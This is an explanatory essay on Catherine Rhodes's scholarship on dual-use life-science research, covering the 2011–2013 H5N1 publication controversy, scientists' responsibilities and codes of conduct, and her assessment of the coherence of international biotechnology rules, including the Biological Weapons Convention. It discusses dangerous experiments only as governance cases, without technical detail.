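# Catherine Rhodes on dual-use research and the governance of synthetic biology

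## Who is Catherine Rhodes, and what is the dual-use problem?

Catherine Rhodes is a scholar of international relations who writes about the treaties, standards, advisory bodies and professional norms that govern biotechnology. Much of her work concerns dual-use research, which is done for legitimate ends but has results that someone could also use to cause harm. She did her doctorate with funding from a project to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. From 2008 to 2015 she worked at the University of Manchester's Institute for Science, Ethics and Innovation. Her *International Governance of Biotechnology* (2010) was the first book in the institute's series on science ethics.

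She then moved to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to the survival of humanity. She managed academic projects there for three years and was executive director from 2019 to 2021. The centre's profile, *Catherine Rhodes*, lists her as a current affiliate of the centre and of a biosecurity research initiative at St Catharine's College, Cambridge. She studies pathogens through treaties and institutions rather than in the laboratory. Throughout her later work, she asks how much of the risk comes from technology and how much from the way people govern it or fail to. In 2018 she said she had no answer yet.

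Five texts hold most of what she has said on the subject.

- *International Governance of Biotechnology* (2010) is a book-length survey of the thirty-seven international regulations that bear on biotechnology. Rhodes wrote it because few policymakers knew the full range of these rules, and she tests whether they work as one system.
- "The future governance of biotechnology" (2015) is chapter 18 of *Preventing Biological Threats* (2015), by Whitby, Novossiolova and colleagues, a free teaching guide from the University of Bradford. Rhodes explains to life scientists how international rules reach their own work.
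- Rhodes's *Scientific freedom and responsibility in a biosecurity context* (2018) is a chapter in *The freedom of scientific research*, edited by Giordano, Harris and Piccirillo (2019), a volume that reached readers in September 2018 despite its later copyright date. It is her most careful statement on when scientific freedom should give way.
- The Future of Life Institute's *Governing Biotechnology, From Avian Flu to Genetically-Modified Babies with Catherine Rhodes* (2018) is a long podcast interview for a general audience, from 30 November 2018. She speaks more loosely there, and more frankly.
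- British Pugwash's *Avoiding Catastrophe from Misuse of Biology* is a 2020 talk for the British branch of a scientists' movement against weapons of mass destruction. Rhodes surveys catastrophic biological risks and lists things scientists can do about them.

### The vocabulary

Rhodes notes that most scientific work has some dual-use potential, but the cases that alarmed policymakers were much more specific. Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, says the problem entered policy in 2001, when Australian scientists reported on an engineered strain of mousepox. The work might have helped control rodent plagues. The strain killed all the mice that had no prior immunity, all the vaccinated ones, and 60 per cent of those with genetic resistance. Mousepox is a relative of smallpox, so the result raised the fear that someone could alter a human virus in the same way. Later that year, letters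 containing anthrax infected twenty-two people in the United States and killed five of them.

The dual-use category covers too much of biology to be much use to regulators, so policymakers work with a narrower one, dual-use research of concern (DURC). The definition Rhodes showed to British Pugwash covers life-science research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply, posing a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The word "directly" excludes work that would become dangerous only after much further invention. A 2004 report from the US National Research Council had already listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", including experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, help a pathogen spread or change the species it can infect. Rhodes reports that academies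 and funders generally agree that only a very small part of research will ever need to be changed, held back or abandoned because of the risk of misuse.

Gain-of-function research literally means any work that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, but in policy debates the phrase usually means work that makes a pathogen more dangerous. The difference between these meanings has caused a good deal of trouble, as discussed below. Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts, devices and systems, or the redesign of existing ones. It overlaps with the other categories but is distinct from them, since a synthetic biologist may never work with a pathogen.

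Biosafety is protection against accidental exposure to biological agents, or their accidental release. The World Health Organization's 2004 laboratory manual defines biosecurity as measures against the loss, theft, misuse, diversion or intentional release of pathogens and toxins. Rhodes gave the Future of Life Institute a much wider definition, in which biosecurity is the protection of human, animal and plant life and health, and to some extent the environment, against biological risks in general. By her definition, a natural outbreak on a farm and an accidental leak from a laboratory are both biosecurity matters. In laboratory guidance, the leak would come under biosafety and the farm outbreak would not be covered.

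Rhodes sometimes uses "biosecurity" more narrowly. Her chapter for Giordano and colleagues, published two months before the interview, limits the word to preventing the deliberate misuse of biology and warns that its meaning changes with context. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization also uses the word in a wide sense, which includes food safety, plant pests and invasive species. The wide sense also suits her 2010 book, which covers rules on animal and plant disease alongside arms control treaties.

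### The avian influenza controversy, 2011–2013

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that people catch from birds. Evans, writing in 2015, put the death rate among human cases at 59 per cent, so a version that passed easily from person to person could be devastating. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, told an influenza conference in Malta that H5N1 could become airborne between mammals. His group had obtained virus that spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Madison, Wisconsin, had similar results. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

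In chapter 2 of Whitby and colleagues, Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist and former secretary of the Dutch academy of sciences' biosecurity committee, describes what followed. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both studies, and the journals' editors asked it to review the manuscripts. The agency consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on dual-use research. On 20 December 2011 the agency announced that the board had advised publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The advice was not binding, but according to van der Bruggen it was the first time anyone had advised against publishing a scientific article in full on dual-use grounds.

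On 20 January 2012, influenza researchers called for a moratorium on work that might create highly pathogenic and highly transmissible H5N1 strains. In February the World Health Organization convened public health and influenza experts, who favoured full publication once biosecurity and communication issues had been dealt with. Critics objected that most of the participants were influenza specialists, who were unlikely to represent security concerns.

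The US board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, unpublished epidemiological information and a classified security briefing. This time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper, while a majority supported publishing Fouchier's subject to some further revisions. As Rhodes recounts in Giordano and colleagues, the majority saw nothing in the new versions that would enable misuse in the near term. The altered viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets, and the revisions made the value for disease surveillance clearer. The board still regarded the papers as dual-use research of concern, but it had changed its estimate of the danger and the benefit.

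Fouchier's paper faced one more obstacle. The Dutch government required an export licence for the manuscript, under rules that no one had previously applied to a life-science paper. Erasmus applied under protest and got the licence in April. Both papers were in print by the end of June 2012. The dispute over the licence outlived them: in September 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government, and Erasmus appealed. The researchers' moratorium lasted about a year. They announced early in 2013 that it had largely met its aims and that work would resume. (US funding pauses and new policies came later.)

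In the 2018 interview, the host, Ariel Conn, said the experiments had made the virus more virulent. Rhodes instead talked about the virus's ability to pass between mammals. A virus can spread well without being especially deadly, and the board changed its mind partly because of this difference.

Rhodes sees the episode mainly as a failure of communication. She told the Future of Life Institute that security specialists had been discussing for at least a decade whether some experiments were too risky to publish in full. They expected such a case to arise but had not made this clear to scientists. Researchers who had permission to do the work suddenly found that they might not be able to publish it, and Rhodes thinks this shocked some of them.

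This seems right about the shock, but the two team leaders were not naive about the danger. Van der Bruggen considers it beyond dispute that both knew the risks of their projects, and Fouchier had served on the Dutch academy's biosecurity advisory board. Sander Herfst, the first author of the Rotterdam paper, said he had expected headlines but never imagined that the US board would object. The researchers were surprised that somebody stepped in, and so late. Rhodes thinks publication is usually too late to intervene.

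### The trouble with "gain-of-function"

People now routinely call these the gain-of-function experiments, but nobody did at first. Van der Bruggen traces the label to the US board's report of March 2012, which used it for possible future experiments of the same kind. The US Department of Health and Human Services then used it in a 2013 framework for funding decisions, where it covered studies that make highly pathogenic H5N1 viruses more transmissible or more pathogenic, or that change the range of hosts they infect. According to a footnote, biologists normally use the term more broadly, for any mutation that gives a protein a new or enhanced activity.

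Rhodes objects to the label on two grounds. First, it is inaccurate, because much of what biologists do adds a function to an organism and poses no security risk. In her 2018 chapter she keeps the phrase in quotation marks and notes that it refers to far more research than the kind that raises biosecurity concerns. Second, she thinks the term came more from the security and policy side, and it made the conversation with scientists harder, because they felt that outsiders were mislabelling their research and dragging harmless work into a discussion of weapons. She does not blame only policymakers, and says scientists should understand that not everyone in policy will know the technical detail.

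She makes this second point tentatively, but there is independent support for it. At a Royal Society meeting in London in December 2013, participants called the term inappropriate and potentially misleading, and discussed replacements such as "experimental modification of microbes". The same doubts came up at a symposium in Washington a year later. Van der Bruggen suspects that such a broad label also diverted the debate. Life scientists understandably defended their work on scientific grounds, so the discussion shifted to its usefulness and the safety of laboratories, and the original question of whether someone might misuse the results got relatively little attention.

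None of the proposed substitutes caught on. Rhodes did not suggest one in the interview and kept using the phrase, as nearly everyone does.

### Protecting health in two opposite ways

In her chapter for Giordano and colleagues, Rhodes sees the main difficulty in the H5N1 affair as a "core tension" between two ways of protecting health, rather than a contest between scientific freedom and security. Work on dangerous pathogens helps people watch for outbreaks, prepare for them and develop treatments. Limits on that work also protect health, because the same pathogens, or the knowledge gained from them, could lead to an outbreak through an accident or a deliberate act.

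More science does not resolve the tension, because new techniques can produce better detection tools but can also help someone make a pathogen more virulent or harder to treat. Secrecy also carries risks, because international disease surveillance depends on laboratories promptly sharing samples, data and findings. Withholding a result to prevent misuse may therefore slow the response to a natural epidemic.

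The tension was acute in the H5N1 case only if the experiments could do a lot of good, which is disputed. Supporters said that such studies raise awareness of pandemic threats and help with the development of vaccines and antiviral drugs. Evans is sceptical that the findings are reliable enough to guide surveillance, because a pandemic strain that arises in nature may not carry the genetic changes seen in the laboratory, and the same change can have different effects in different strains. Even useful findings would save lives only if manufacturers could produce enough vaccine and health systems could deliver it, which Evans doubts would happen in a pandemic. If he is right, the case for limits was stronger here than Rhodes's even-handed description suggests. He does accept one argument against censoring papers after the fact, which is that the World Health Organization's framework for pandemic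 influenza relies on countries sharing information.

The danger is no easier to measure. Van der Bruggen says even security experts struggle to estimate how likely terrorists are to want such results or be able to use them. He complains that many life scientists play down the possibility, while some security experts reason from the worst case.

Rhodes told the Future of Life Institute that H5N1 research could bring real benefits but also posed great risks. Since both would fall on society as a whole, she argued that scientists alone should not choose between them. She does not try to work out whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

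## What do scientists owe, and how far can they govern themselves?

Few scientists would dispute Rhodes's premise that the freedom to do research comes with responsibilities. In *Scientific freedom and responsibility in a biosecurity context* she adds that some of these responsibilities justify limits on that freedom, which can come from scientists themselves or from outside. It is harder to say what the responsibilities include.

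Scientists' responsibilities have traditionally concerned good conduct within science, such as honest handling of data, fair authorship, peer review and proper treatment of human subjects and laboratory animals. Rhodes calls these internal responsibilities, while external ones concern the effects of research on everyone else. She wants scientists to treat preventing the misuse of results as part of ordinary good practice too, although it seems at first to be an external responsibility. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, set some precedent for this in 2012 when it listed the misuse of biological agents as an irresponsible research practice. Rhodes is not sure that many scientists know about such guidance, or accept that their professional duties include preventing misuse.

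Openness is the norm most at stake. Academies treat publication as both a duty and a core freedom, and they have struggled to say when it should be restricted. Rhodes quotes a 2012 report in which the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, says openness has legitimate boundaries where someone could use research to threaten security. The same report cites an earlier finding that restricting information is unlikely to prevent misuse and might even encourage it. Rhodes does not try to reconcile the two, but quotes the World Health Organization's view that scientific freedom, scientific progress, public health, safety and security all matter and that none has absolute priority. This view rules out the extreme positions but gives little help to a researcher deciding whether to publish a particular paper.

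### A two-way bargain

Rhodes argues that scientists owe something to society because their work changes other people's lives and because other people pay for it, through taxes or what they buy. She takes the idea of a two-way relationship partly from the Manchester Manifesto Group's *Who Owns Science?*, a statement mostly about patents that her Manchester institute helped to lead. According to the manifesto, society should provide "just and effective conditions" for knowledge to grow, and scientists should help policymakers understand the science. Rhodes applies the same idea of mutual obligations to biosecurity.

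In *Scientific Responsibility and Development* (2010), Rhodes and the biologist John Sulston, who chaired the Manchester institute, had also argued that the scientific community has a responsibility to contribute to development because it can contribute a great deal. If they are right, the biosecurity problem is harder, because a virologist who gives up a risky but useful project may be failing in a duty.

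Policymakers, in turn, should seek out evidence, consider how rules will affect laboratory work, and make clear which threats are serious. Rhodes asked the Future of Life Institute why anyone should expect scientists to know of a danger that policymakers had not told them about. But her 2018 chapter notes that the World Health Organization's 2006 guidance on laboratory biosecurity listed studies of how H5N1 spreads as an area that needed ethical examination and international review. That was five years before the ferret experiments became public, yet the later dispute still took the researchers by surprise. Policymakers have to get such warnings out of guidance documents and to the people who design and approve experiments.

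The public is the third responsible group. Rhodes does not want society to single out one community for blame when something goes wrong. The public's role is the least developed part of her argument. When her interviewer asked how scientists, policymakers and the public could communicate better, she described meetings where scientists, policymakers and people who follow investment look ahead together, and reports that academies send to international negotiations. Both are sensible, but neither gives ordinary citizens an obvious way to take part in the decision.

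Rhodes does not think every scientist needs to take up policy work, because academies and professional associations can collect evidence on scientists' behalf, for example when the British parliament holds an inquiry into genetically modified insects. Her argument to scientists who reject responsibility for misuse is that policymakers will write rules anyway, and that those rules are more likely to be bad without scientific advice.

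### Reviewing research before it starts

Rhodes thinks publication is too late a stage for control because a paper submitted to a journal may already be online. Intervening then is also hard on scientists, whose careers depend on publishing. She would rather raise the question of misuse when researchers design a project and apply for money, while they can still change their plans. In Britain, the Wellcome Trust, the Medical Research Council and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council already ask applicants and reviewers to consider the risk of misuse.

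Funders have power over biologists, since few can do much without a grant. But as Rhodes points out, asking about security risks on a grant application is only useful if the applicant can recognize them.

Some dangerous results also come as a surprise. The Australian mousepox team was trying to make a contraceptive for mice and did not expect such a lethal strain. A reviewer could easily have approved that proposal. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, describes the general problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easiest to steer when people know least about its effects. Review therefore needs to start early and continue as the work goes on. Rhodes reports that the US biosecurity board recommended this in 2016 for the riskiest gain-of-function research, with a review before funding and continuing oversight afterwards. Journals would still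 be needed as a last check, even if they are a poor one.

### Foreseeing what a stranger might do

Rhodes thinks it is easier to deal with a scientist who knowingly does something wrong than with one whose useful work is later misused by somebody else. The scientist and the person who misuses the work may never meet or even work in the same country, so it is hard to see how the scientist could judge what that person will do.

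Predicting misuse is harder still when the danger comes from combining separate advances. A biological weapon requires a harmful microbe and a way to spread it. One team may be studying the microbe while another, in a different field, works out something that would help disperse it. Both have good reasons for their research, and neither has made anything like a weapon. Rhodes asks how scientists could be expected to predict that their work might be combined, but she leaves the question open.

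In a 2005 statement, the world's science academies said that scientists should always consider the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of their work. In *Taking Due Care*, Kuhlau, Eriksson and colleagues (2008) examined the moral obligations proposed for life scientists as fear of bioterrorism grew. The bioethicist Michael Selgelid, who is stricter than most, argues that scientists bear significant responsibility for foreseeable bad outcomes even if they did not foresee them, and that failing to think about such outcomes is negligence.

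Selgelid's discussion of the mousepox case shows that this standard may demand little in practice. Anyone who wanted to use the technique on smallpox would need the smallpox virus, which officially exists in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. The risk therefore depended largely on whether samples had leaked from the old Soviet weapons programme, and detailed information about that is classified. The Australian scientists could not have assessed the risk properly, however conscientious they were.

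It seems fair, then, to expect a researcher to recognise a result that falls into a known category of concern and take it to someone better placed to judge. It is unreasonable to expect the same person to predict progress in aerosol physics. Funders are more likely to anticipate such advances because they see proposals from many fields. Rhodes's chapter quotes a 2015 statement in which the three British funders ask about projects that have very little potential for misuse in themselves but that work in other disciplines could make dangerous. Their example is research on a toxin that is hard to get into the human body until someone in materials science or aerosol physics finds a way to deliver it. Even a well-informed funder will miss some combinations, particularly when the second advance comes years after the first.

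### Codes of conduct and training

Codes of conduct are the most popular tool for spreading these responsibilities. BWC member states took up the subject in 2005. The academies' statement appeared that November, before a December BWC meeting in Geneva, and academies in more than sixty countries endorsed it, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. Under the statement, scientists should refuse research that has only harmful consequences, and a clear conscience does not excuse anyone from thinking about misuse. *Microorganisms*, an article on biosecurity awareness, describes the statement as a set of principles on which others could base their own codes.

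Later efforts mostly repeated earlier ones. At their 2011 review conference, BWC states encouraged voluntary codes and a "culture of responsibility" among scientists. *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety* gives the text from the next review conference, in 2016, which is almost the same. Some countries went further on their own. *Is Malaysia Ready for Human Gene Editing* describes a draft national code that Malaysian officials and scientists discussed at a 2015 workshop. Its ten elements include risk assessment, the reporting of misuse, and the supply and transport of materials. In 2021 the academies' international network endorsed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, principles that institutions and governments can use to write or improve their codes.

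*Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* compares eight codes and finds much of the same advice in them. Scientists should routinely assess their projects for possible misuse, change them to reduce the risk, and report and document what they find. They should also follow the rules, protect sensitive material and data, and teach others.

People who intend harm will ignore a voluntary code, as critics point out, but codes are mainly for well-meaning scientists who might unknowingly help them. Selgelid discusses a more serious objection, that a code general enough for everyone to accept may be too vague to settle a real case, while a detailed one will provoke disagreement. A rule such as "modify your research to reduce risks" leaves open how much useful knowledge a team should give up.

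Rhodes thinks scientists need more than knowledge of the dual-use problem. In her chapter for Whitby and colleagues, she quotes a 2012 paper by the ethicist Frida Kuhlau and others on what they call ethical competence. They argue that a culture of responsibility requires people who can reflect on a difficult situation and act on their conclusions, as well as people who know that dual-use research exists. Preparing a doctoral student to tell a supervisor that an experiment should not go ahead takes more than an hour's lecture on the BWC. Sundaram points out that supervisors usually set the direction of a student's research and control the money and equipment, so students need their institution's backing to object without damaging their careers.

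Awareness is still low. A 2024 assessment by IDSA, an Indian defence research institute, describes efforts to educate life scientists about biosecurity as fragmented and widely varied in content and format. In its training material for laboratory staff, the Public Health Agency of Canada describes a concerning gap in awareness and engagement among life scientists, and cites a March 2025 survey of 127 researchers at a major American university. Interviews with life scientists in Switzerland after the H5N1 papers suggest that Kuhlau's distinction matters. All the interviewees knew about the debate, but few had considered dual-use questions in their own work. Most supported some form of regulation.

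*Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026) notes that scholars agree that everyone involved in such research has ethical responsibilities. This agreement does not show that people fulfil them. Surveys and interviews have examined what scientists know and think, but it remains unclear whether laboratories with a code of conduct design their experiments differently from those without one.

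### The limits of self-governance

People who favour self-governance usually point to Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists met in 1975 to discuss the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. Leading researchers had already called for a voluntary pause on some experiments, although no harm had occurred. Those at the conference agreed on guidelines that matched safety precautions to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. *Pathogen Security* credits the scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting early, and adds that guidelines are easier to update than laws.

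Two facts make Asilomar a less encouraging precedent for dual-use research. According to Sundaram, the organisers left biological warfare off the agenda, and the participants included about 150 molecular biologists and only one bioethicist. The guidelines also soon stopped being voluntary. A committee of the National Institutes of Health took them over, and they came to govern all recombinant DNA work at any institution that received federal money for it, so government funding helped to enforce rules that scientists had written.

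When her interviewer brought up Asilomar and asked whether biologists were unusually ethical, Rhodes replied that they do think about ethics but have too much to think about. With medical consent, animal welfare, sustainable development and environmental protection to consider as well, they can easily overlook biosecurity. It is also hard to fit the subject into a crowded science curriculum. Courses that do cover it reach students at only one stage of their careers, and Rhodes wants senior scientists to be trained too.

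She also thinks biologists know too little about past biological weapons programmes, which always involved scientists. Other chapters in Whitby and colleagues cover the Soviet programme and apartheid South Africa's Project Coast. A researcher who has never heard of these programmes may find it hard to believe that anybody would use a paper on viruses or toxins to develop weapons.

Training can reduce ignorance, but it does little to change incentives. Scientists compete to publish first, and countries compete to lead in promising fields, so a team that holds back may lose credit for a result to a rival. Rhodes suggests changing the incentives but does not say how. Without such a change, self-governance requires scientists to act against their own interests for the benefit of strangers.

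### Gene-edited babies and gene drives

Rhodes gave her interview the week the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, before she or her host knew the details. She said that, based on early reports, several layers of control had failed at once. She would have expected the funder, the university, the government or the researcher's colleagues to notice and step in, but apparently none did.

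She was more encouraged by the response from scientists working on gene editing, who quickly condemned the experiment as unethical and irresponsible, partly because nobody yet knew whether editing human embryos was safe. Rhodes said a reaction like that would put her off doing the same if she worked in a similar area. She also saw a role for scientists in finding common ground where governments cannot. Years earlier, states that disagreed about the status of the embryo had managed only a non-binding UN declaration against human cloning.

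Peer pressure probably does deter some people, but this case makes it look more effective than it is. The condemnation came after the babies were born, and it was nearly unanimous because the breach was so clear. Breaches are seldom that clear in dual-use research. In the H5N1 dispute, respected scientists disagreed about whether the work was wrong, and a community divided in this way cannot put much pressure on anyone. Peer pressure therefore works best on the kind of case Rhodes considers easier.

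A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to more offspring than normal inheritance would allow, so it can spread through a wild population. Rhodes says that scientists in this field, by contrast, were quite proactive in asking how to assess and govern the risks, and told regulators that their work did not fit existing rules. She uses this to counter the idea that scientists always resist regulation. She says most scientists encounter regulation as forms and restrictions, and may not notice that policy also funds and promotes their work.

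The gene-drive researchers recognised a problem that their own norms could not settle and asked for outside help, a step that is easy to overlook in arguments about self-governance. This works only if scientists are willing to speak up, so it would not have stopped He Jiankui.

### How much can scientists be trusted to decide?

Selgelid and Sundaram see much the same difficulties but draw different conclusions. Selgelid wants codes of conduct to form part of a wider system of regulation. He accepts that officials tend to favour security and may not understand the value of the science. But scientists have the opposite bias, and they often lack both the training and the secret information needed to judge a threat. For the hardest cases he proposes a mixed panel of scientists, security experts, ethicists, members of the public and government representatives. A code would then only need to set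 out when a scientist should refer a project or paper to others. Professional bodies could make compliance a condition of membership, funders could make it a condition of a grant, and governments could write parts of the code into law.

This answers the complaint that codes are vague, because a scientist can follow a rule about when to ask for advice without knowing the answer. It does not help a scientist who fails to notice that there is anything to ask about.

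Sundaram, a researcher at the Cambridge centre that Rhodes used to direct, thinks governance includes everything that shapes and steers a technology, and that much of it happens within research communities. She lists many ways to influence these communities, including university courses, professional societies, collective pledges, and decisions about whose money to accept. She thinks critics see governance too narrowly, as a choice between strict control from above and leaving scientists alone.

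Her best example is "DIY biology", which people practise in community laboratories outside universities and companies. Sundaram found that many of these laboratories, which outsiders often imagine as lawless, make members sign up to a code of ethics, and that some interview newcomers or require people to work in pairs. In 2020 members of the community published their own safety handbook. They have a strong motive to be careful, since one accident could ruin the whole movement's reputation. Her evidence comes partly from interviews with members, who may describe their laboratories generously. The laboratories must also obey national safety laws. Still, working in pairs is a simple and sensible precaution that they introduced without needing a regulator to devise it.

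Sundaram and Selgelid disagree less than they seem to. Sundaram counts laws and treaties as part of the system she describes, and Selgelid thinks codes can build trust and spread knowledge. They differ over how far scientists can be relied on to govern themselves. Sundaram's account of research with dangerous pathogens gives Selgelid some support. She finds little sign of ethical engagement in that field beyond compliance with safety law, and says outsiders have usually been the ones to raise safety and security concerns. Rhodes wants scientists to have a stronger culture of responsibility, but she also expects policymakers to limit some of their freedoms on security grounds.

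## Can national and international rules control risky research?

Governments have already agreed on many rules that affect biotechnology, and Rhodes counts thirty-seven in her 2010 book. She includes both binding treaties and voluntary standards if any state can adopt them, and leaves out regional and bilateral agreements. The thirty-seven fall into seven areas where biotechnology matters and states cannot achieve enough by acting alone.

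| Area | Rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Health and disease | 13 | International Health Regulations, laboratory manuals, food safety guidelines |
| Trade | 9 | World Trade Organization agreements on health measures and patents |
| Drugs | 5 | UN drugs conventions, World Anti-Doping Code |
| Arms control | 4 | BWC, Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Social and ethical matters | 4 | UN Declaration on Human Cloning |
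| Environment | 2 | Convention on Biological Diversity, Cartagena Protocol |
| Development | 0 | Only clauses in other agreements |

States wrote most of these rules for other purposes, at different times and in different organisations. Rhodes asked whether they still work as one system, a quality she calls coherence.

Her test of whether a set of rules is coherent has sixteen parts. The rules should share a main purpose, principles, history and definitions. They should refer to one another where necessary and not conflict. They should also have similar legal force, the same ways of settling disputes and a single organisation to look after them. Her model is the Geneva Conventions and their protocols, seven texts that protect people who are not fighting in a war or can no longer fight. These texts and the three UN drugs conventions pass every part of the test.

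The biotechnology rules do not clearly pass any part of Rhodes's assessment. She counts twelve failures and four ambiguous results, although her summary table marks thirteen failures. The rules come closest to passing on complementary provisions, since many of them support one another, but she also found provisions that conflict. Fifteen organisations share responsibility for the rules, but some rules have no organisation responsible for them.

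### When two rules conflict

The tension between free trade and biodiversity is an example of the problem Rhodes has in mind. The Cartagena Protocol, an agreement on moving living modified organisms across borders, lets a country refuse a genetically modified seed as a precaution because it might breed with wild plants, even if there is not yet good evidence that it would.

World Trade Organization rules give countries less room to impose restrictions. The agreement on health measures requires sufficient scientific evidence for a restriction. If the evidence is insufficient, a country may act provisionally, but it must look for more information and review its decision within a reasonable time. The agreement does not list the Cartagena Protocol among its accepted sources of standards. A separate agreement on technical barriers forbids restrictions that are tighter than a legitimate aim requires.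 It is uncertain which agreement would apply to the seed.

The trade organisation's Appellate Body considered the precautionary principle in a dispute over hormones, but refused to take a position on its status in international law. It accepted that governments commonly act with prudence when a risk to human health may be irreversible. Rhodes points out that this reasoning does not seem to cover threats to the environment, so a country that followed the Cartagena Protocol could lose a trade case.

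### A framework of principles

Rhodes rejects both scrapping the existing rules to start again and negotiating a single treaty. Many of the existing rules serve other useful purposes, and scrapping them would probably leave no controls for several years while states negotiated new ones. A single treaty would have to cover too many subjects, and it would add to the overlap if states refused to remove those subjects from existing treaties. States could amend the rules separately in the long run, but each has its own amendment procedure, and someone would have to coordinate them all.

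Rhodes prefers an international framework of principles, which need not be legally binding. States would choose from principles they have already accepted, try to decide which should take priority, and then work out which rules to change. Meanwhile, the organisations could cooperate more. For instance, the World Intellectual Property Organization gave the World Health Organization information about patents on the avian influenza virus, which informed a 2008 report on pandemic preparedness.

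States would find it hardest to agree on the framework where they most need it. Countries that disagree about modified seed disagree about whether precaution or open trade should come first, and a list of both principles would not help them. Ranking the principles would help, but states that could agree on a ranking could probably amend the rules as well. Rhodes admits that the task would be very difficult. Cooperation between organisations is more practical, though it also depends on their member states. When she was writing, the biodiversity convention's secretariat had repeatedly and unsuccessfully applied to observe the relevant trade committees.

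### Is incoherence really the problem?

Rhodes argues that incoherent rules leave states unsure which ones apply and what other states will do. By her count, this makes it harder for international regulation to perform thirteen of the fifteen functions it should. The argument is plausible, but she does not demonstrate it. Many of her examples describe things that could go wrong, and she does not compare the results of coherent and incoherent sets of rules.

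Her test is also very hard for this collection to pass. States adopted the four Geneva Conventions together in 1949, on one subject. Rhodes assembled the biotechnology collection herself from seven areas, so it would be surprising if the rules shared a purpose or an organisation. The three UN drugs conventions pass as a set of their own, but they also belong to the set of thirty-seven that fails. Rhodes notices a version of this problem when she asks whether the rules are self-contained, and she cannot reach a conclusion because she chose them for their relevance to biotechnology.

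The political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in 2011 that a "regime complex", a group of loosely linked agreements, could handle climate change better than one comprehensive treaty because it would be more flexible across issues and easier to adapt over time. The same may be true of biotechnology, where an organisation can revise a laboratory manual much faster than states can renegotiate a treaty.

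Rhodes notes that fragmentation may give states more forums in which to promote their values, but she warns that powerful states can move an issue to whichever forum suits them, a tactic known as forum-shifting. On genetically modified food, for example, World Trade Organization rules seem closer to the American approach, while the Codex Alimentarius, a set of international food standards, seems closer to the European one. Extra forums probably help rich states most, since they can afford to be active in all of them.

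For dual-use research, the gaps in the rules matter more than the contradictions between them. None of the thirty-seven rules sets a binding limit on how dangerous a legitimate experiment may be. The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons, which the H5N1 researchers were not making. Making the rules consistent without adding such a limit would have left those experiments just as lawful.

### From the treaty body to the laboratory bench

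International rules rarely bind scientists directly. In 2015 Rhodes used a simplified example from the World Organisation for Animal Health to show how a new standard reaches them.

1. The organisation's Biological Standards Commission decided that its manual for veterinary laboratories needed more guidance on analysing biological risks, and sent a draft to member states.
2. A temporary group of technical experts helped to revise the draft.
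3. The World Assembly, which represents the member states, voted to add the material to the manual.
4. National veterinary authorities issued guidance to their laboratories.
5. Laboratory managers wrote new procedures and trained their staff.
6. The staff changed how they worked.

Scientists can influence the standard during the first three steps, as members of expert groups or by advising their governments. After that, its success depends on people within each country. National governments can give a voluntary standard legal force by writing it into law or making it a condition of a laboratory's licence, and then send inspectors to check compliance. Funders can refuse money to a project before it begins. Institutions adapt general rules to their own buildings and staff, control access to dangerous materials, and build working relationships with the local police and emergency services. A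 country that has no inspectors or money for training may vote for a new standard and see little change in its laboratories.

The World Health Organization's laboratory guidance reaches scientists in much the same way. Rhodes pointed out in 2015 that its biosafety manual dated from 2004 and its biosecurity guidance from 2006. The organisation has since replaced both and, in 2022, published a framework for the responsible use of the life sciences, which deals directly with misuse. All three current documents are voluntary. In the 2020 biosafety manual, the organisation advises laboratories to match their precautions to the risks of the particular work, and relies less on fixed categories of organism. The 2024 biosecurity guidance also covers newer problems such as cybersecurity.

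### Why states regulate lightly

Rhodes told the Future of Life Institute that economic competition is a barrier to collective action. Governments expect new technology to bring growth, so they have a strong incentive to regulate it less strictly than other countries do when they see an advantage in it. She would like to slow down some technologies, or at least their application, until people understand the risks, but she concedes that this is "a difficult sell".

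Scientists can also move their research. In her book, Rhodes quotes a Royal Society warning that, without global cooperation, misguided scientists could take unsafe work to another country. She suggested in the interview that something similar had happened with gain-of-function research, and that China increased its experiments while the United States had a moratorium, but she gave no evidence for this. (The transcript reads "wrapped up", but she was talking about countries racing each other, so she probably said China "ramped up" its experiments.)

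A country that regulates research lightly puts its own people at risk, since a leak from a laboratory would probably make local people ill first. But the leak may never happen, while the investment and prestige arrive quickly. A government might therefore take the risk, particularly if it expects its rivals to do the same.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has only a small Implementation Support Unit, while the Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent organisation and a Scientific Advisory Board. BWC members review scientific advances at conferences every five years, and from 2012 to 2015 they also discussed them at annual meetings. In 2015, Rhodes reported concerns that these reviews were not frequent or thorough enough.

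In her 2020 talk to British Pugwash, Rhodes proposed strengthening the support unit and the review of science. She also listed "Verification?" and Article X, which gives states the right to exchange equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Article X matters especially to poorer countries. Rhodes warned that unkept promises destroy trust, and that inequality gives countries less reason to join international efforts to manage new technologies.

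There are good reasons to doubt that national and international rules can control risky research. A vaccine maker and a weapons maker can use the same microbes and much of the same equipment, so inspectors would often have to judge what the work was for. States spent years negotiating a verification protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

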